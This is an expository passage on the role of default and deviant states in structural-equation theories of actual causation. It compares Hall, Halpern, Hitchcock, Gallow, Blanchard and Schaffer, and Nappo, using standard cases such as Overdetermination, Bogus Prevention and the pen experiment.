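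On Maudlin's explanation, people first treat the window and the wall as one thing, a protected window. Its default is to remain untouched, and a cricket ball is no threat to it, so there is nothing to prevent. McDermott's question leads them to think of the window by itself. Now the ball is a threat, and the catcher deflects it. Whichever way we divide the situation, the same thing would have happened if the catcher had missed, so we can't use this counterfactual to decide which default is correct. Maudlin considers both divisions legitimate. He is less sure why people start by grouping the wall with the window, and says that only many more examples could test the possible explanations.

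### What would have been there instead

Hall claims that we often need defaults to make counterfactuals definite, not just to supplement them. An event can usually fail to occur in many ways. If Suzy had not thrown her rock at that exact moment, she might have thrown it a tenth of a second later, and the window would still have broken. To exclude such near-copies, Lewis proposed that we imagine the event cut cleanly out of history, with nothing resembling it left behind.

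Hall objects that excising an event leaves a gap, and we still have to decide what fills it. When we excise Suzy's throw, we imagine her standing there holding the rock, which seems too obvious to mention. When we excise a neuron's firing, we imagine the neuron silent. In both cases we have filled the gap with a default state.

The default is less obvious for a rock in a sealed room fitted with pressure detectors. Whether the detectors would have given a different reading without the rock depends on what we imagine in its place. Suppose the rock takes up a hundredth of the room. If we replace it with empty space, the air spreads into the gap and the pressure falls by about one per cent. If we replace it with air at the same pressure as the rest, the reading stays the same. Both defaults are equally reasonable, since empty space is what remains when we take the matter away and air is what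 normally fills the unoccupied parts of a room. The laws of physics determine what follows from each replacement, but not which replacement "without the rock" means.

This is a good argument against treating counterfactuals as wholly independent of defaults. It gives weaker support to Hall's particular use of defaults, for two reasons. First, a default supplies the alternative to the actual state only when the actual state is deviant. The assassin leaves the coffee alone, which is already the default. To ask what would have happened otherwise, we have to choose a particular deviation, and the choice matters because the antidote might neutralise one dose of poison but not five. Second, once we have chosen two values for each variable, every counterfactual in the model is definite, but the two-rock and antidote stories are still isomorphic. Choosing an alternative to the actual state doesn't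 determine which of the two states is the default.

### Four colours and two reasons

Some systems may have no default state. Hall imagines a cellular automaton, a grid like the one in Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell has one of four colours and no colour is the default. The question "what if this cell had not been red?" then has no single answer, and we have to consider each of the other three colours separately.

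A simple rule shows how much the answers can differ. The cells are in a row, and each colour has a number: red is 0, green 1, blue 2 and yellow 3. At each step, a cell's new number is the sum of its two neighbours' numbers minus its own, and we add or subtract 4 as needed to stay between 0 and 3. No colour has a special role, because a row of any single colour stays the same, and adding 1 to every cell before a step gives the same result as adding it afterwards. Suppose that all the cells start red, and consider one cell and the neighbour on its right.

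| Neighbour's starting colour | Cell after one step | Cell after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Red (actual) | Red | Red |
| Green | Green | Blue |
| Blue | Blue | Red |
| Yellow | Yellow | Blue |

After two steps the cell is red. It would have been blue if the neighbour had started green or yellow, but still red if the neighbour had started blue. So we can't say whether the cell's colour depended on the neighbour being red without specifying the alternative. It depended on the neighbour being red instead of green, but not on it being red instead of blue. Making blue the default would give one definite answer, but nothing about the automaton would justify that choice. Researchers who replace an activation inside a neural network face a similar choice of replacement value.

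Hall conjectures that the mind is more like this automaton than like a neuron diagram, and infers that we should be suspicious of asking which of two sufficient reasons a person acted on. Suppose a woman takes a job that pays well and is close to her family, and either consideration would have been enough. We naturally ask which was her operative reason, as if the other were only a backup. In a neuron diagram such a question has a clear answer, because we can see which chain of firings reached the effect and which stopped short. If mental states are more like colours, they have no equivalent of a neuron's not firing, and there may be no fact about which reason was operative.

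The conjecture is more plausible for some mental states than for others. It is hard to say what the woman's attitude to her family would be "by default", since indifference is as much an attitude as affection or resentment. But a person can also have a good reason and never think of it. If the woman learned only after accepting the job that it was near her family, we can tell without a theory of mental defaults that its location played no part in her decision.

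## How default states separate the isomorphic cases

The value X = 1 represents Suzy's throw in the model of Overdetermination and the absence of poison in the model of Bogus Prevention. But throwing a rock is a deviant state, while unpoisoned coffee is in its default state. A theory that accounts for this difference can treat the two stories differently even though their equations and values match. Such theories use defaults in different ways, so they can agree about this pair and disagree about other cases.

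### Hall's reductions

Hall considers variants of the actual situation, which we get by changing some exogenous values and letting the equations determine the rest. A variant is a *reduction* if every variable in it has either its actual value or its default value, so a reduction can leave out some of what actually happened but can't add anything new. C is a cause of E if there is a reduction in which both still occur and E would not have occurred without C.

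In Overdetermination, we can set Suzy's throw to its default value, not throwing. Billy's throw and the shattering keep their actual values, so this is a reduction. In this reduction, the window would not have shattered if Billy had not thrown, so Billy's throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is Suzy's.

In Bogus Prevention, the king's survival depends on the antidote only if there is poison in the coffee. Poison is neither the actual state of the coffee nor its default, so no reduction includes it. The antidote is therefore not a cause of the king's survival. This verdict depends only on the default for the poison, so it is the same whether we take the antidote's default from the bodyguard's daily habit or from what people usually put in coffee.

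The rule applies to every variable, including those we don't change directly. In the trainee assassin story, we can remove the supervisor's intention to shoot, and the victim's death then depends on the trainee's shot. To make the death depend on the supervisor's intention, we would have to stop the trainee from shooting. But then the supervisor would shoot, which is neither what happened nor a default. So the trainee's shot is a cause and the supervisor's intention is not. Halpern and Pearl needed their test (b) to get this result.

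The same rule separates figures 12 and 14. In both diagrams, E depends on C once we switch the state of neuron G:

| | Figure 12 | Figure 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual state of G | Silent | Firing |
| State of G after the switch | Firing | Silent |
| Does E now depend on C? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the variant a reduction? | No | Yes |

The two switches correspond under the isomorphism, but only the one in figure 14 returns a neuron to its default. In figure 12, the only other exogenous neuron we could silence is A, and E doesn't fire without A. So C is a cause in figure 14 but not in figure 12, as Hall wanted. Under the earlier recipes, C counted as a cause in figure 12 because we could silence C while holding D at its actual value. Hall's account doesn't allow this, because D's value has to be determined by its inputs.

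Halpern does not compare his own theory with Hall's, on the grounds that Hitchcock had already found several serious problems with it. It is easy to see how trouble can arise. Add a neuron H to the diagram for early preemption, so that C stimulates H, A inhibits it, and H stimulates E:

B = A(1 − C)
H = C(1 − A)
E = max(C, B, H)

A and C fire, B and H stay silent, and C is the only neuron that stimulates E. C is surely a cause of E's firing. But if we silence A to remove the backup, H starts to fire. Firing is neither H's actual state nor its default, so the variant is not a reduction. If we leave A firing, E doesn't depend on C, because B would take over. Hall's account therefore fails to count C as a cause, so the rule that correctly excluded the supervisor's intention is too strict here.

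### Protected Window

Hall's verdicts also change when we change the defaults. McDermott's example of the catcher, the wall and the window, which we can call Protected Window, shows this clearly. The window breaks only if someone throws the ball, nobody catches it and there is no wall:

S = T(1 − K)(1 − L)

S represents the shattering, T the throw, K the catch and L the presence of the wall. The actual values are 1 for T, K and L, and 0 for S.

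Whether the catch kept the window intact depends on the wall's default state, even though the equations and actual values are the same either way. If the wall is there by default, no reduction removes it, so the window is safe with or without the catch, and the catch is not a cause. If the default is for there to be no wall, a reduction can remove it. Whether the window survives then depends on the catch, so the catch is a cause.

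These opposite verdicts match people's shifting answers about the example. Hall's account can explain why McDermott's question changes their minds if the question changes the wall's default. It can also explain why people credit the first catcher more readily when a second one replaces the wall. Walls normally stay in place, but nobody expects a spare catcher in front of a window, so it's easier to imagine the second catcher gone. But we have to settle the wall's default before we can get a definite answer about it.

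### Halpern's ranking of worlds

Halpern keeps the definition of causation he developed with Pearl and adds a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. A world assigns a value to every variable in the model. Its rank is a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity, and a higher rank means a less normal world. "If p, then typically q" is true when q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p holds.

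The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they are more likely to change something exceptional than something routine. Halpern's example is a man who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually heavy traffic, and gets home ten minutes late. He would also have been on time if he had left at 5:20, but we blame the traffic.

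Halpern adds this to test (a), the part of the recipe that requires a setting of the variables in which the effect depends on the candidate cause. Under the new clause, the setting without the candidate (the witness) must hold in some world at least as normal as the actual one, meaning a world whose rank is no higher.

If children don't typically throw rocks at windows, we can rank the worlds in Overdetermination by the number of throws. The actual world has rank 2, and the witness for Billy's throw, in which neither child throws, has rank 0. The clause admits the witness, and Billy's throw is a cause. For the antidote story, Halpern gives these ranks:

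| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No poison, no antidote | 0 |
| Antidote only (the actual world) | 1 |
| Poison only (the witness) | 1 |
| Poison and antidote | 2 |

These ranks make the antidote a cause. Both worlds have rank 1, so the witness is as normal as the actual world and the clause admits it. He concludes that the antidote is not a cause, because he takes the witness, which contains poison, to be less normal than the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock repeat the ranks and his conclusion in their paper on the art of modelling.

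We could repair this by requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world. Halpern considered that rule and rejected it because it gives the wrong result for elections. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six votes should be a cause of the victory. But if all patterns of voting are equally normal, no witness is strictly more normal than the actual world, so no vote would be a cause.

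The other repair is to give the poison-only world a higher rank. This is easy to justify if adding antidote is normal, perhaps because the bodyguard does it every morning. The actual world then has rank 0, and a world with poison and no antidote departs from normality in two ways. The higher rank is harder to justify if adding antidote is as unusual as adding poison. We would then have to judge one more normal than the other just to get the right verdict.

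### A partial order and graded causes

In their later paper on graded causation, Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this comparison by replacing the ranks with a partial order, in which two worlds can be incomparable. Numerical ranks don't allow this, because any two numbers can be compared. As a working rule, one world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and no variable has a less typical one. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are usually incomparable.

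In Bogus Prevention, the actual world is more typical than the witness in having no poison, but less typical in having an antidote. Neither world is at least as normal as the other, so the clause excludes the witness and the antidote is not a cause. The absence of poison has the same witness, so it isn't a cause either, which Halpern and Hitchcock don't find especially counterintuitive. In Overdetermination, the world with no throws is more typical than the actual world with respect to both throws, so both are still causes.

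Whether the antidote counts as a cause again depends on the default for the poison. Some readers objected that assassins typically poison people. If we accepted that, the witness would be more normal than the actual world, and the antidote would be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that poisoning is morally wrong, and also unusual from the victim's point of view.

Typical values alone are not enough to reach the right verdict in the story of the assistant bodyguard and Buddy, who adds poison only because the assistant has already added the antidote. In the witness, Buddy adds poison although there is no antidote. If we compare the two acts separately, the witness looks more normal than the actual world, because it contains the same poison and no antidote. The assistant's antidote would then count as a cause of the victim's survival.

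Halpern and Hitchcock answer that we should also consider how Buddy's act depends on the assistant's. It is most typical for Buddy never to add poison, less typical for him to add it only after the antidote, and least typical for him to add it regardless. In the actual world, he follows the second pattern to stage a rescue, but in the witness he follows the third. The witness is therefore less typical than the actual world in this respect and more typical in another. This makes the two worlds incomparable, so the clause excludes the witness. In the matching preemption story, the witness is a world in which neither assassin poisons the drink. It is more normal than the actual world, so the first assassin's poisoning is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock think the same method handles Hall's diagrams.

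They normally assume that it is typical for variables to follow their equations, but this solution makes an exception. They can remove the exception by adding a variable for Buddy's intentions, with the values benign, deceitful and murderous. They conjecture that adding variables in this way always works formally, but they don't claim that the new variables always correspond to something real.

The order can also be used to grade causes. A candidate may have several witnesses, and its grade depends on the most normal of them. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call something a cause when its best witness is more normal than its rivals'. They apply this to Knobe and Fraser's experiment about the pens. The professor and the assistant each take one, which leaves none for an important message, so the problem depends equally on both. On a scale from −3 to +3, subjects rated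 the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same claim about the assistant −1.2. A world where only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than one where only the professor does, so the professor has the more normal best witness.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could also take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant's own act was the same. That rise would be hard to explain if people judged each act separately, but we would expect it if they compare candidate causes with one another.

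Grading also lets causation weaken along a chain. Suppose a lit match ignites rum on a ship, the ship burns, its insurer loses a fortune, and an unstable insurance executive commits suicide. The suicide depends on the match only if there is rum nearby, there is other flammable material, the ship is insured and the executive is unstable. The match's best witness has to keep all of these unusual conditions. The best witness for the insurer's loss has to keep only the executive's instability and can otherwise be normal, so the loss is a better cause of the suicide than the match. How much causation weakens depends on how unusual the conditions are, not simply on the number of links.

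The normality order affects which witnesses count but not which counterfactuals are true. The philosopher Franz Huber proposed combining normality and causal structure in a single system of rankings. Halpern and Hitchcock argue against this in a companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), because social rules and moral norms can affect what is normal but not what the equations describe.

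### Hitchcock's self-contained networks

In his earlier paper on prevention and preemption, Hitchcock uses defaults to decide when the but-for test is reliable. He defines the network between a candidate cause and its effect as those two variables and every variable on a route between them. The network is self-contained if each variable that depends on others in the network takes its default value when those others have their default values and everything outside the network has its actual value. Under this condition, which Hitchcock calls the Principle of Sufficient Reason, nothing in the network leaves its default state unless something else in the network has done so.

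In a self-contained network, he proposes, our judgements of causation closely follow counterfactual dependence. Outside such networks, dependence has a different significance. This gives four possibilities, each with an example:

| | Self-contained | Not self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| The effect depends on the candidate | Cause: a lone throw breaks a window | Parasitic dependence: an antidote neutralises real poison |
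| The effect does not depend on the candidate | Not a cause: the unneeded antidote | Use another theory: one of two simultaneous throws |

The network in Bogus Prevention contains only the antidote and the king's survival. The absence of poison lies outside it, so we keep that fixed. Without the antidote, the king still lives, which is his default state, so the network is self-contained. His survival doesn't depend on the antidote, and the antidote is not a cause. In Overdetermination, the network for Billy's throw contains his throw and the window, but not Suzy's throw. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still breaks the window. A default state in the network then leads to a deviant one, so the network is not self-contained.

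The but-for test therefore no longer settles whether Billy's throw is a cause, so Hitchcock turns to a more elaborate counterfactual theory. His weaker test from 2001 counts the throw as a cause. It also counts the antidote as a cause, but we no longer need to use it in that case.

Hitchcock's theory also gives the right verdict on the assistant's antidote. If the assistant adds nothing, neither does Buddy, and the victim lives, so the network is self-contained and survival doesn't depend on the antidote. The theory handles Figure 12 less well, although the pattern is the same. Neuron A lies outside the network from C to E and keeps firing, so E fires even when every other neuron in the network is silent. The network therefore isn't self-contained, and Hitchcock has to use another theory. His first test, from 2001, counts C as a cause, the verdict Hall wanted to avoid.

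The remaining category, parasitic dependence, covers ordinary prevention and omission. If there really is poison in the coffee, survival depends on the antidote, but the network isn't self-contained because removing the antidote leads to death. Hitchcock leaves open whether this is causation. Since people disagree about that, he asks that a theory identify how such cases resemble and differ from standard ones.

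### Passing on a departure from default

In *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021), J. Dmitri Gallow connects causes and defaults more directly, suggesting that a cause transmits deviant, or non-inertial, behaviour to its effect. This resembles Maudlin's view that we look for causes when something departs from its inertial behaviour, but Gallow develops the idea within causal models. He also wants verdicts about causation to stay the same when an inessential variable is removed from a model.

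The idea fits Hall's diagrams well. In figure 14, firing can pass from C to E, but in figure 12 it can't, because the neuron F between them is silent. The idea also fits the two stories. Billy's throw departs from a default and leads to another departure, the broken window. The bodyguard also departs from a default if he doesn't normally add antidote, but the king stays alive, which is not a departure.

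Real prevention is harder for this account to explain. When an antidote neutralises poison, the victim also stays alive, but many people would say that the antidote saved him. The antidote stops a departure from reaching the victim instead of passing one on. If this is causation, we need to say how stopping a departure differs from the unneeded protection in Bogus Prevention.

### Labels on values or an order of worlds

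Hall, Hitchcock and Gallow need only label each value of each variable as default or deviant. Halpern's ranking and the later partial order compare whole worlds, which requires much more information, since a model with n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ worlds. In simple cases we can derive the order from labels using the working rule, and the companion paper argues that the causal structure and the order can often be described briefly.

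The extra information is useful when what is normal for one variable depends on another. Halpern describes a hospital with a hundred doctors, one of whom is responsible for a particular patient. Nobody treats the patient, who stays ill. Any of the hundred could have cured him, but we blame only the doctor assigned to him. No single default for "doctor 2 treats the patient" is right in every situation, because treating him is normal for doctor 2 if the hospital has assigned her to him and abnormal otherwise. Halpern's ranking handles this:

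| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned, and none treats the patient | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats the patient | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned, and none treats the patient | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned, and a different one treats the patient | 3 |

Suppose doctor 1 was assigned. The actual world has rank 2. The witness for doctor 1's omission has rank 1, so the clause admits it. The witness for any other doctor's omission has rank 3, so the clause excludes it.

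An order can also compare departures from default. Suppose that Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. In law, Anne's negligence is a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless but not if he acted maliciously. Halpern and Hitchcock treat carelessness as more typical than negligence, and negligence as more typical than malice. Anne's negligence then has a better witness than Bob's carelessness, but a worse one than his malice. Labels alone would mark all three as deviant without ranking them. The order doesn't fully reproduce the legal rule, because Anne's negligence still counts as a cause when Bob is malicious, though a lesser one.

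The theories differ most clearly on background conditions. A match starts a fire in a room with ordinary air. The fire needs both the match and oxygen, so F = min(M, O), and all three variables are 1. The but-for test counts both as causes. Hall's account does too, because the actual situation is trivially a reduction of itself, so anything an effect depends on is a cause. Hall accepts this and holds that a complete list of the fire's causes must include the oxygen. For the same reason, his account counts all hundred doctors' omissions as causes of the patient's illness.

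Halpern and Hitchcock don't count the oxygen as a cause, because its witness, a world with a lit match and no oxygen, is less normal than the actual world. In Hitchcock's earlier theory, the presence of oxygen is a default, but with the match lit it leads to a fire, so the network from oxygen to fire isn't self-contained. The fire therefore depends on the oxygen only parasitically, whereas the match is a cause in the full sense. On a simple reading of Gallow's idea, the oxygen has no departure from default to pass on. If the fire happens in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the presence of oxygen is deviant, and all of these approaches can count it as a cause.

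Hall's theory and Halpern and Hitchcock's differ because they use defaults to restrict different things. Hall restricts the changes we may make to the surrounding circumstances, but not the alternative to the candidate cause. We may suppose that there was no oxygen, however abnormal that would be. Halpern and Hitchcock judge how normal the whole witness is, including the absence of oxygen. Hall's weaker restriction is enough to separate Billy's throw from the antidote, and figure 14 from figure 12. The isomorphic pairs therefore give no reason to deny that oxygen is a cause of the fire. Halpern and Hitchcock need separate support for denying it, which they find in how people ordinarily select causes.

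## Three objections to defaults

In *Cause without Default* (2017), Blanchard and Schaffer argue that causal models should not distinguish default from deviant states. Their abstract on PhilPeople gives three reasons. Defaults introduce unclear choices with too few constraints. They don't solve the problems their supporters say they do. And they don't fit the most plausible psychological accounts of how norms influence thinking in general. Blanchard and Schaffer propose choosing better variables instead.

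### A free parameter

A free parameter is a quantity that a theory leaves open, so we can set it to fit the evidence. This is often harmless. Newton's theory of gravity doesn't fix the mass of Jupiter, but astronomers can work it out from the orbit of one moon. They then have to use the same figure for the other moons, where it could turn out to be wrong. A posit is ad hoc if our only reason to accept it is the result we want it to explain, and it has no other consequences we could check.

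Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, quotes Blanchard and Schaffer's complaint that defaults come close to "a free parameter" and let the theorist "hand-write the result she wants". For example, in the model Z = max(X, Y), with every variable at 1, a theorist using Hall's account can count Y = 1 as a cause of Z = 1 by choosing 0 as the default for X, or avoid that verdict by choosing 1.

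An order of worlds leaves even more room. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. Her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. They would have lived if the weather had been cooler or if the neighbour had watered them. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's omission caused their death, and Halpern and Hitchcock find an order to match each of four positions:

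| Position on omissions | How normal is the world where the neighbour waters? | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Less normal than the actual world | No |
| Always causes | At least as normal as the actual world, and close to a world with cool weather | Yes, and about as good a cause as the weather |
| Causes of a secondary kind | At least as normal as the actual world, but well below a world with cool weather | Yes, but a lesser one than the weather |
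| Causes only when someone breaks a norm | At least as normal as the actual world only if she ought to have watered | Only if she ought to have watered |

Halpern and Hitchcock see this flexibility as an advantage, because it explains how people can agree on what depends on what and still disagree about causes. A critic can reply that a formalism that fits all four positions gives us no reason to prefer one of them. Fischer also doubts that the first row describes its supporters correctly. Philosophers who deny that omissions are causes do so for metaphysical reasons. They needn't think that omissions are especially normal, and often omissions aren't. For example, people breathe more often than they fail to, and the law may require us to help someone in danger. If Fischer is right, the order in the first row only records a conclusion that these philosophers reached on other grounds, which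 makes it ad hoc in the sense above.

Choosing a default is harder when norms conflict. Nappo describes a train that a random switch sends onto a blocked mountain track. Engineers activate a safety system that clears the track just in time, and the train arrives. Leaving the track blocked could be the default because clearing it may be rare and departs from a state of rest. But clearing it could also be the default, because it is part of the engineers' job and complies with the law. We could give morality and law priority over frequency, but we would need a reason why a theory of causation should rank them that way. Or we could let the context decide, but then we would need to know which features of the context matter.

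Halpern and Hitchcock's partial order gives the wrong answer here. It allows two worlds to be incomparable when different kinds of normality are involved. If the actual world and the world without the safety system are incomparable, the normality clause excludes the second as a witness, so the engineers' action doesn't count as a cause of the train's arrival, although it plainly was one.

Sometimes no norm applies. In another of Nappo's cases, the track by the sea is blocked, the random switch sends the train through the mountains, and the train arrives. The switch's position was a cause of the arrival. But neither position is more frequent, more proper or more lawful than the other, so Nappo thinks a defender of defaults has no reason to call them equally normal except that the verdict requires it. This seems too harsh, since even odds are a good independent reason to do so. Nappo also worries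 that the witness would be less normal than the actual world, because trains normally arrive. But Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically follow their equations. If the switch points to a blocked track, it is typical for the train not to arrive, so its failure to arrive shouldn't count against the witness.

Nappo's third train is more troublesome. It travels at 250 km/h, meets a red light and has to stop. At 225 km/h it would not have met the red light. The higher speed seems to have caused the stop, but we know of no frequency or rule that makes either speed more normal. If the two speeds are equally normal, the clause admits the witness and the speed is a cause. If they are incomparable, the clause excludes the witness and the speed is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock insist that equal normality and incomparability are different, but either description fits when we have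 no norm to go by.

Their reply to the general charge is that choosing variables involves judgement too. The equations are objective only once we have chosen the variables. Fischer uses this point against Blanchard and Schaffer, who would leave out a variable if it represents a possibility that nobody takes seriously. Which possibilities we take seriously presumably depends on what we think is normal. The reply is fair but only a partial defence, because a modeller who uses defaults has to choose them as well as the variables. Nappo adds that modellers at least have some rules for choosing variables, such as including enough of them to represent the essential features of the situation. He finds no comparable rules for deciding what is normal.

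A stronger reply is to fix the defaults before asking what caused what. In Knobe and Fraser's story about the pens, a department's policy states who may take them, so we can tell who broke it without knowing who caused the shortage. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that this wouldn't work for the rule "don't cause problems", since we would need to identify the cause before we could tell who had broken the rule. But where we can apply the norm without first deciding what the cause was, we can use the default to make a prediction that might fail. If the policy changes to let professors take pens, people should become less willing to call the professor's act a cause, and they did in the later experiment by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose. Such a default is not ad hoc, because we fix it from a written policy and then check it against people's judgements.

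Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, tries to remove the extra parameter by using a single ranking of worlds, which he treats as objective, for both counterfactuals and normality. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where A holds. The ranks must meet two constraints, both modelled on Lewis's rules for deciding which possible worlds are most similar to ours. Under the first, which concerns the laws, a world that violates an equation should be less normal than a world that obeys them all. The second concerns agreement with the facts of the actual world.

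A forest fire shows how a single ranking can respect both normality and the equations. A fire is less normal than no fire, but lightning with a fire is more normal than lightning without one, because lightning without a fire would violate the equation. The same ranking therefore supports the counterfactual that lightning would have started a fire. Huber proves that a single ranking that respects both normality and the equations preserves all the claims about counterfactuals, laws, causes and actual facts that the model supported when it represented the two separately.

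This makes the theory more unified, but the constraint about laws doesn't determine the default for the king's coffee. All four combinations of poison and antidote satisfy the equation in that story, so the constraint doesn't rank them.

### Reversing the norm

If defaults explain why the antidote differs from Billy's throw, changing the defaults should change the verdicts, even if the equations and actual values stay the same. Suppose the assassin poisons the king's coffee every morning but refrains today, and the bodyguard has added the antidote. It still seems wrong to say that the antidote saved the king, because there was no poison for it to neutralize.

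Halpern and Hitchcock reply to this version that poisoning is morally wrong and unusual from the victim's point of view, so it remains atypical whatever the assassin's habits. Both reasons disappear if the story is set in a country that executes prisoners with poisoned coffee. The law requires the poison, the public approves of it, and the prisoner expects it. Today the executioner forgets to add it. A sympathetic guard has put antidote in the cup, and the prisoner lives. The witness for the guard's antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. This world is now more normal than the actual one in both respects, so Halpern and Hitchcock's definition counts the antidote as a cause of the prisoner's survival. But the prisoner survived because the executioner forgot the poison, which left the antidote with nothing to neutralise.

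The example of the two rocks gives a similar result. Suppose Suzy and Billy are demolition workers whose job is to break the windows of a condemned building. Each throws a rock, the rocks arrive together, and the window shatters. Both throws are usual, permitted and required. The world where neither worker throws is therefore less normal than the actual world, and the clause excludes it as a witness. As a result, neither throw is a cause, and neither are the two together, even though the workers obviously broke the window.

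A defender could say that throwing a rock is still a departure from rest, and that rest is the relevant default here. But in the pen experiment the departmental rule has to matter more than rest, since both people departed from rest by taking a pen. Without a principle for deciding which default takes priority, the choice of default is still a free parameter.

These reversals affect some theories more than others. In the story of the habitual poisoner, Hitchcock's theory of self-contained networks still gives the right verdict. The poison lies outside the network between the antidote and the king's survival, so its default makes no difference. Hall's theory also avoids the reversal, because coffee that nobody touches contains no poison, whatever the law or the assassin's habits.

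To test Hall's theory, we need a case where poison is present unless someone interferes. Suppose a well naturally contains arsenic. Someone filters the water, and a servant who doesn't know this adds an antidote to a glass of it. The drinker survives. If the water's default is to contain arsenic, a reduction can put the arsenic back, and survival then depends on the antidote. Hall's account therefore counts the antidote as a cause, although the filter had already removed the arsenic. Hall could reply that filtered water stays clean if left alone, so clean water is now the default. This gives the right verdict, but only because we base the default on the water's state after the filtering.

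Nappo reverses a norm in the story about the engineers. Suppose that they distrust the daily reports about the track and routinely activate the safety system every time, as a precaution. On the day when the track really is blocked, their action still seems to have caused the train to arrive. But if we treat the routine action as typical, the world without it becomes less normal than the actual one, and the action no longer counts as a cause. Nappo concludes that the simplest explanation of why our judgement stays the same is that it was never relative to a default.

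The difficulty is general. An anonymous referee worried that, on Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, a typical event can never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. A heart's regular beating, for example, would not be a cause of the blood's circulation. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a solution for one such example, in which a dam holds in exceptionally heavy rain and saves a town. Dams typically hold, but it would not be atypical for one to break in such rain, so we can admit the witness in which it breaks. This solution doesn't help with the heart or with the engineers, who activate the system whatever the state of the track. Hall's theory avoids the problem because it doesn't require the alternative to the candidate cause to be normal.

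Nappo's claim that the verdict stays the same rests on his own judgement, and norms do make a difference in some cases. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, by O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, discusses a case in which Mike knocks over a bottle. Jack would have caught it, but Peter stops him, and the contents spill. Most people think that Mike caused the spill to a greater degree than Peter did. As the title indicates, norms can moderate such judgements. But for the engineers, the normality clause predicts a change from "cause" to "not a cause", which is different from a change in how strongly people agree with a causal claim.

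Nappo also describes a case that matches Overdetermination in both its equations and its defaults. Suzy throws a ball to Billy across a field, not knowing that a transparent partition now stands between them. Billy's dog leaps up and catches the ball just before it hits the partition. Let P stand for the raised partition, D for the dog's catch and N for Billy's not receiving the ball. Then N = max(P, D), and all three variables are 1, as in Overdetermination. The partition and the catch are both abnormal, just as rock-throwing is. Yet the partition, which the ball never touched, doesn't seem to have kept the ball from Billy. If that is right, and both rocks broke the window in Overdetermination, then the isomorphism argument works against equations with defaults just as it worked against equations alone.

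An obvious response is to include what happened to the ball. Let H stand for its hitting the partition and M for its being in the dog's mouth:

H = P(1 − D)
M = D
N = max(H, M)

Nappo argues that this doesn't help, because with the partition up Billy would not have received the ball whatever the dog did. But he overlooks part of Halpern and Pearl's test (b), under which we can also return H to its actual value of 0. If the dog misses and the ball still doesn't hit the partition, Billy receives it even with the partition up. The partition therefore fails the test, as the supervisor's intention does in the story of the trainee assassin, while the dog's catch passes. So Nappo is right that defaults don't rescue the three-variable model, but wrong that the larger model fails too, since it gives the right verdicts without any defaults. This supports Blanchard and Schaffer's remedy more than Nappo's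 pessimism about structural equations.

### A bias or part of the concept

Blanchard and Schaffer accept that norms influence what people call a cause, but they deny that a theory of causation should include this influence. In a draft of the chapter that Nappo quotes, they distinguish between intuitions that come from our grasp of the concept of causation and those that come from general biases in our thinking. They compare causation with probability. People may overestimate the risk of a plane crash because crashes are easy to remember, but nobody would revise the probability calculus to match their estimates.

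Both sides have to explain the results of the pen experiment. In Knobe and Fraser's story, both professors and assistants usually take pens, although the department's receptionist has repeatedly emailed the professors to remind them of the rule. The experimenters randomly gave each subject one of two statements, "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem", and asked how far they agreed, so no subject had to choose between the two people.

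On average, subjects agreed with the statement about the professor and disagreed with the one about the assistant. The two people differed in whether the rule allowed them to take pens. How common each act is can't explain the responses, since professors and assistants both usually take pens, and neither can dependence, since the shortage depended equally on both acts.

The size of the effect is less certain, since the professor's average rating in the replication by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose was almost exactly neutral. The phrase "caused the problem" is also close in meaning to "is to blame for the problem", so some subjects may have judged blame rather than causation.

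One explanation of the effect is that breaking a rule makes an alternative easier to think of. When we read that the professor shouldn't have taken a pen, we readily imagine that he didn't, and we notice that there would then have been a pen for the message. We are less likely to imagine the assistant leaving the pen she was allowed to take, although that would have made the same difference. Psychologists have found a related effect on judgements about freedom: people are more inclined to say that someone acted freely if they regard the alternatives as normal. They have also shifted causal judgements without using a norm, by making a particular alternative seem more relevant. If norms work through a general process of this kind, Blanchard and Schaffer can explain the pen experiment without adding anything to causal models.

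Schaffer had already argued in *Causal Contextualism* (2012) that causal claims are sensitive to contrasts, and that this explains everything others use defaults to explain. A contrast is the alternative we compare a cause or effect with, as when we compare taking a pen with buying one. Norms could then influence our judgements by affecting which contrast we use. This is plausible for the pens, but contrasts alone don't distinguish Billy's throw from the antidote, because each variable in those models has only two values and so the contrasts match.

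Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the influence of norms is part of what makes the concept of actual causation useful. They draw on Hitchcock and Knobe's argument that we use causal judgements to decide where to intervene. To prevent another shortage, the department should enforce its rule against professors taking pens rather than stop the assistants, who are allowed to take them. A concept that directs our attention to the professor helps us do this. Halpern and Hitchcock also cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who argues that we use causal judgements to identify relationships that will hold in other circumstances, which gives us a reason to concentrate on what makes a difference in normal circumstances.

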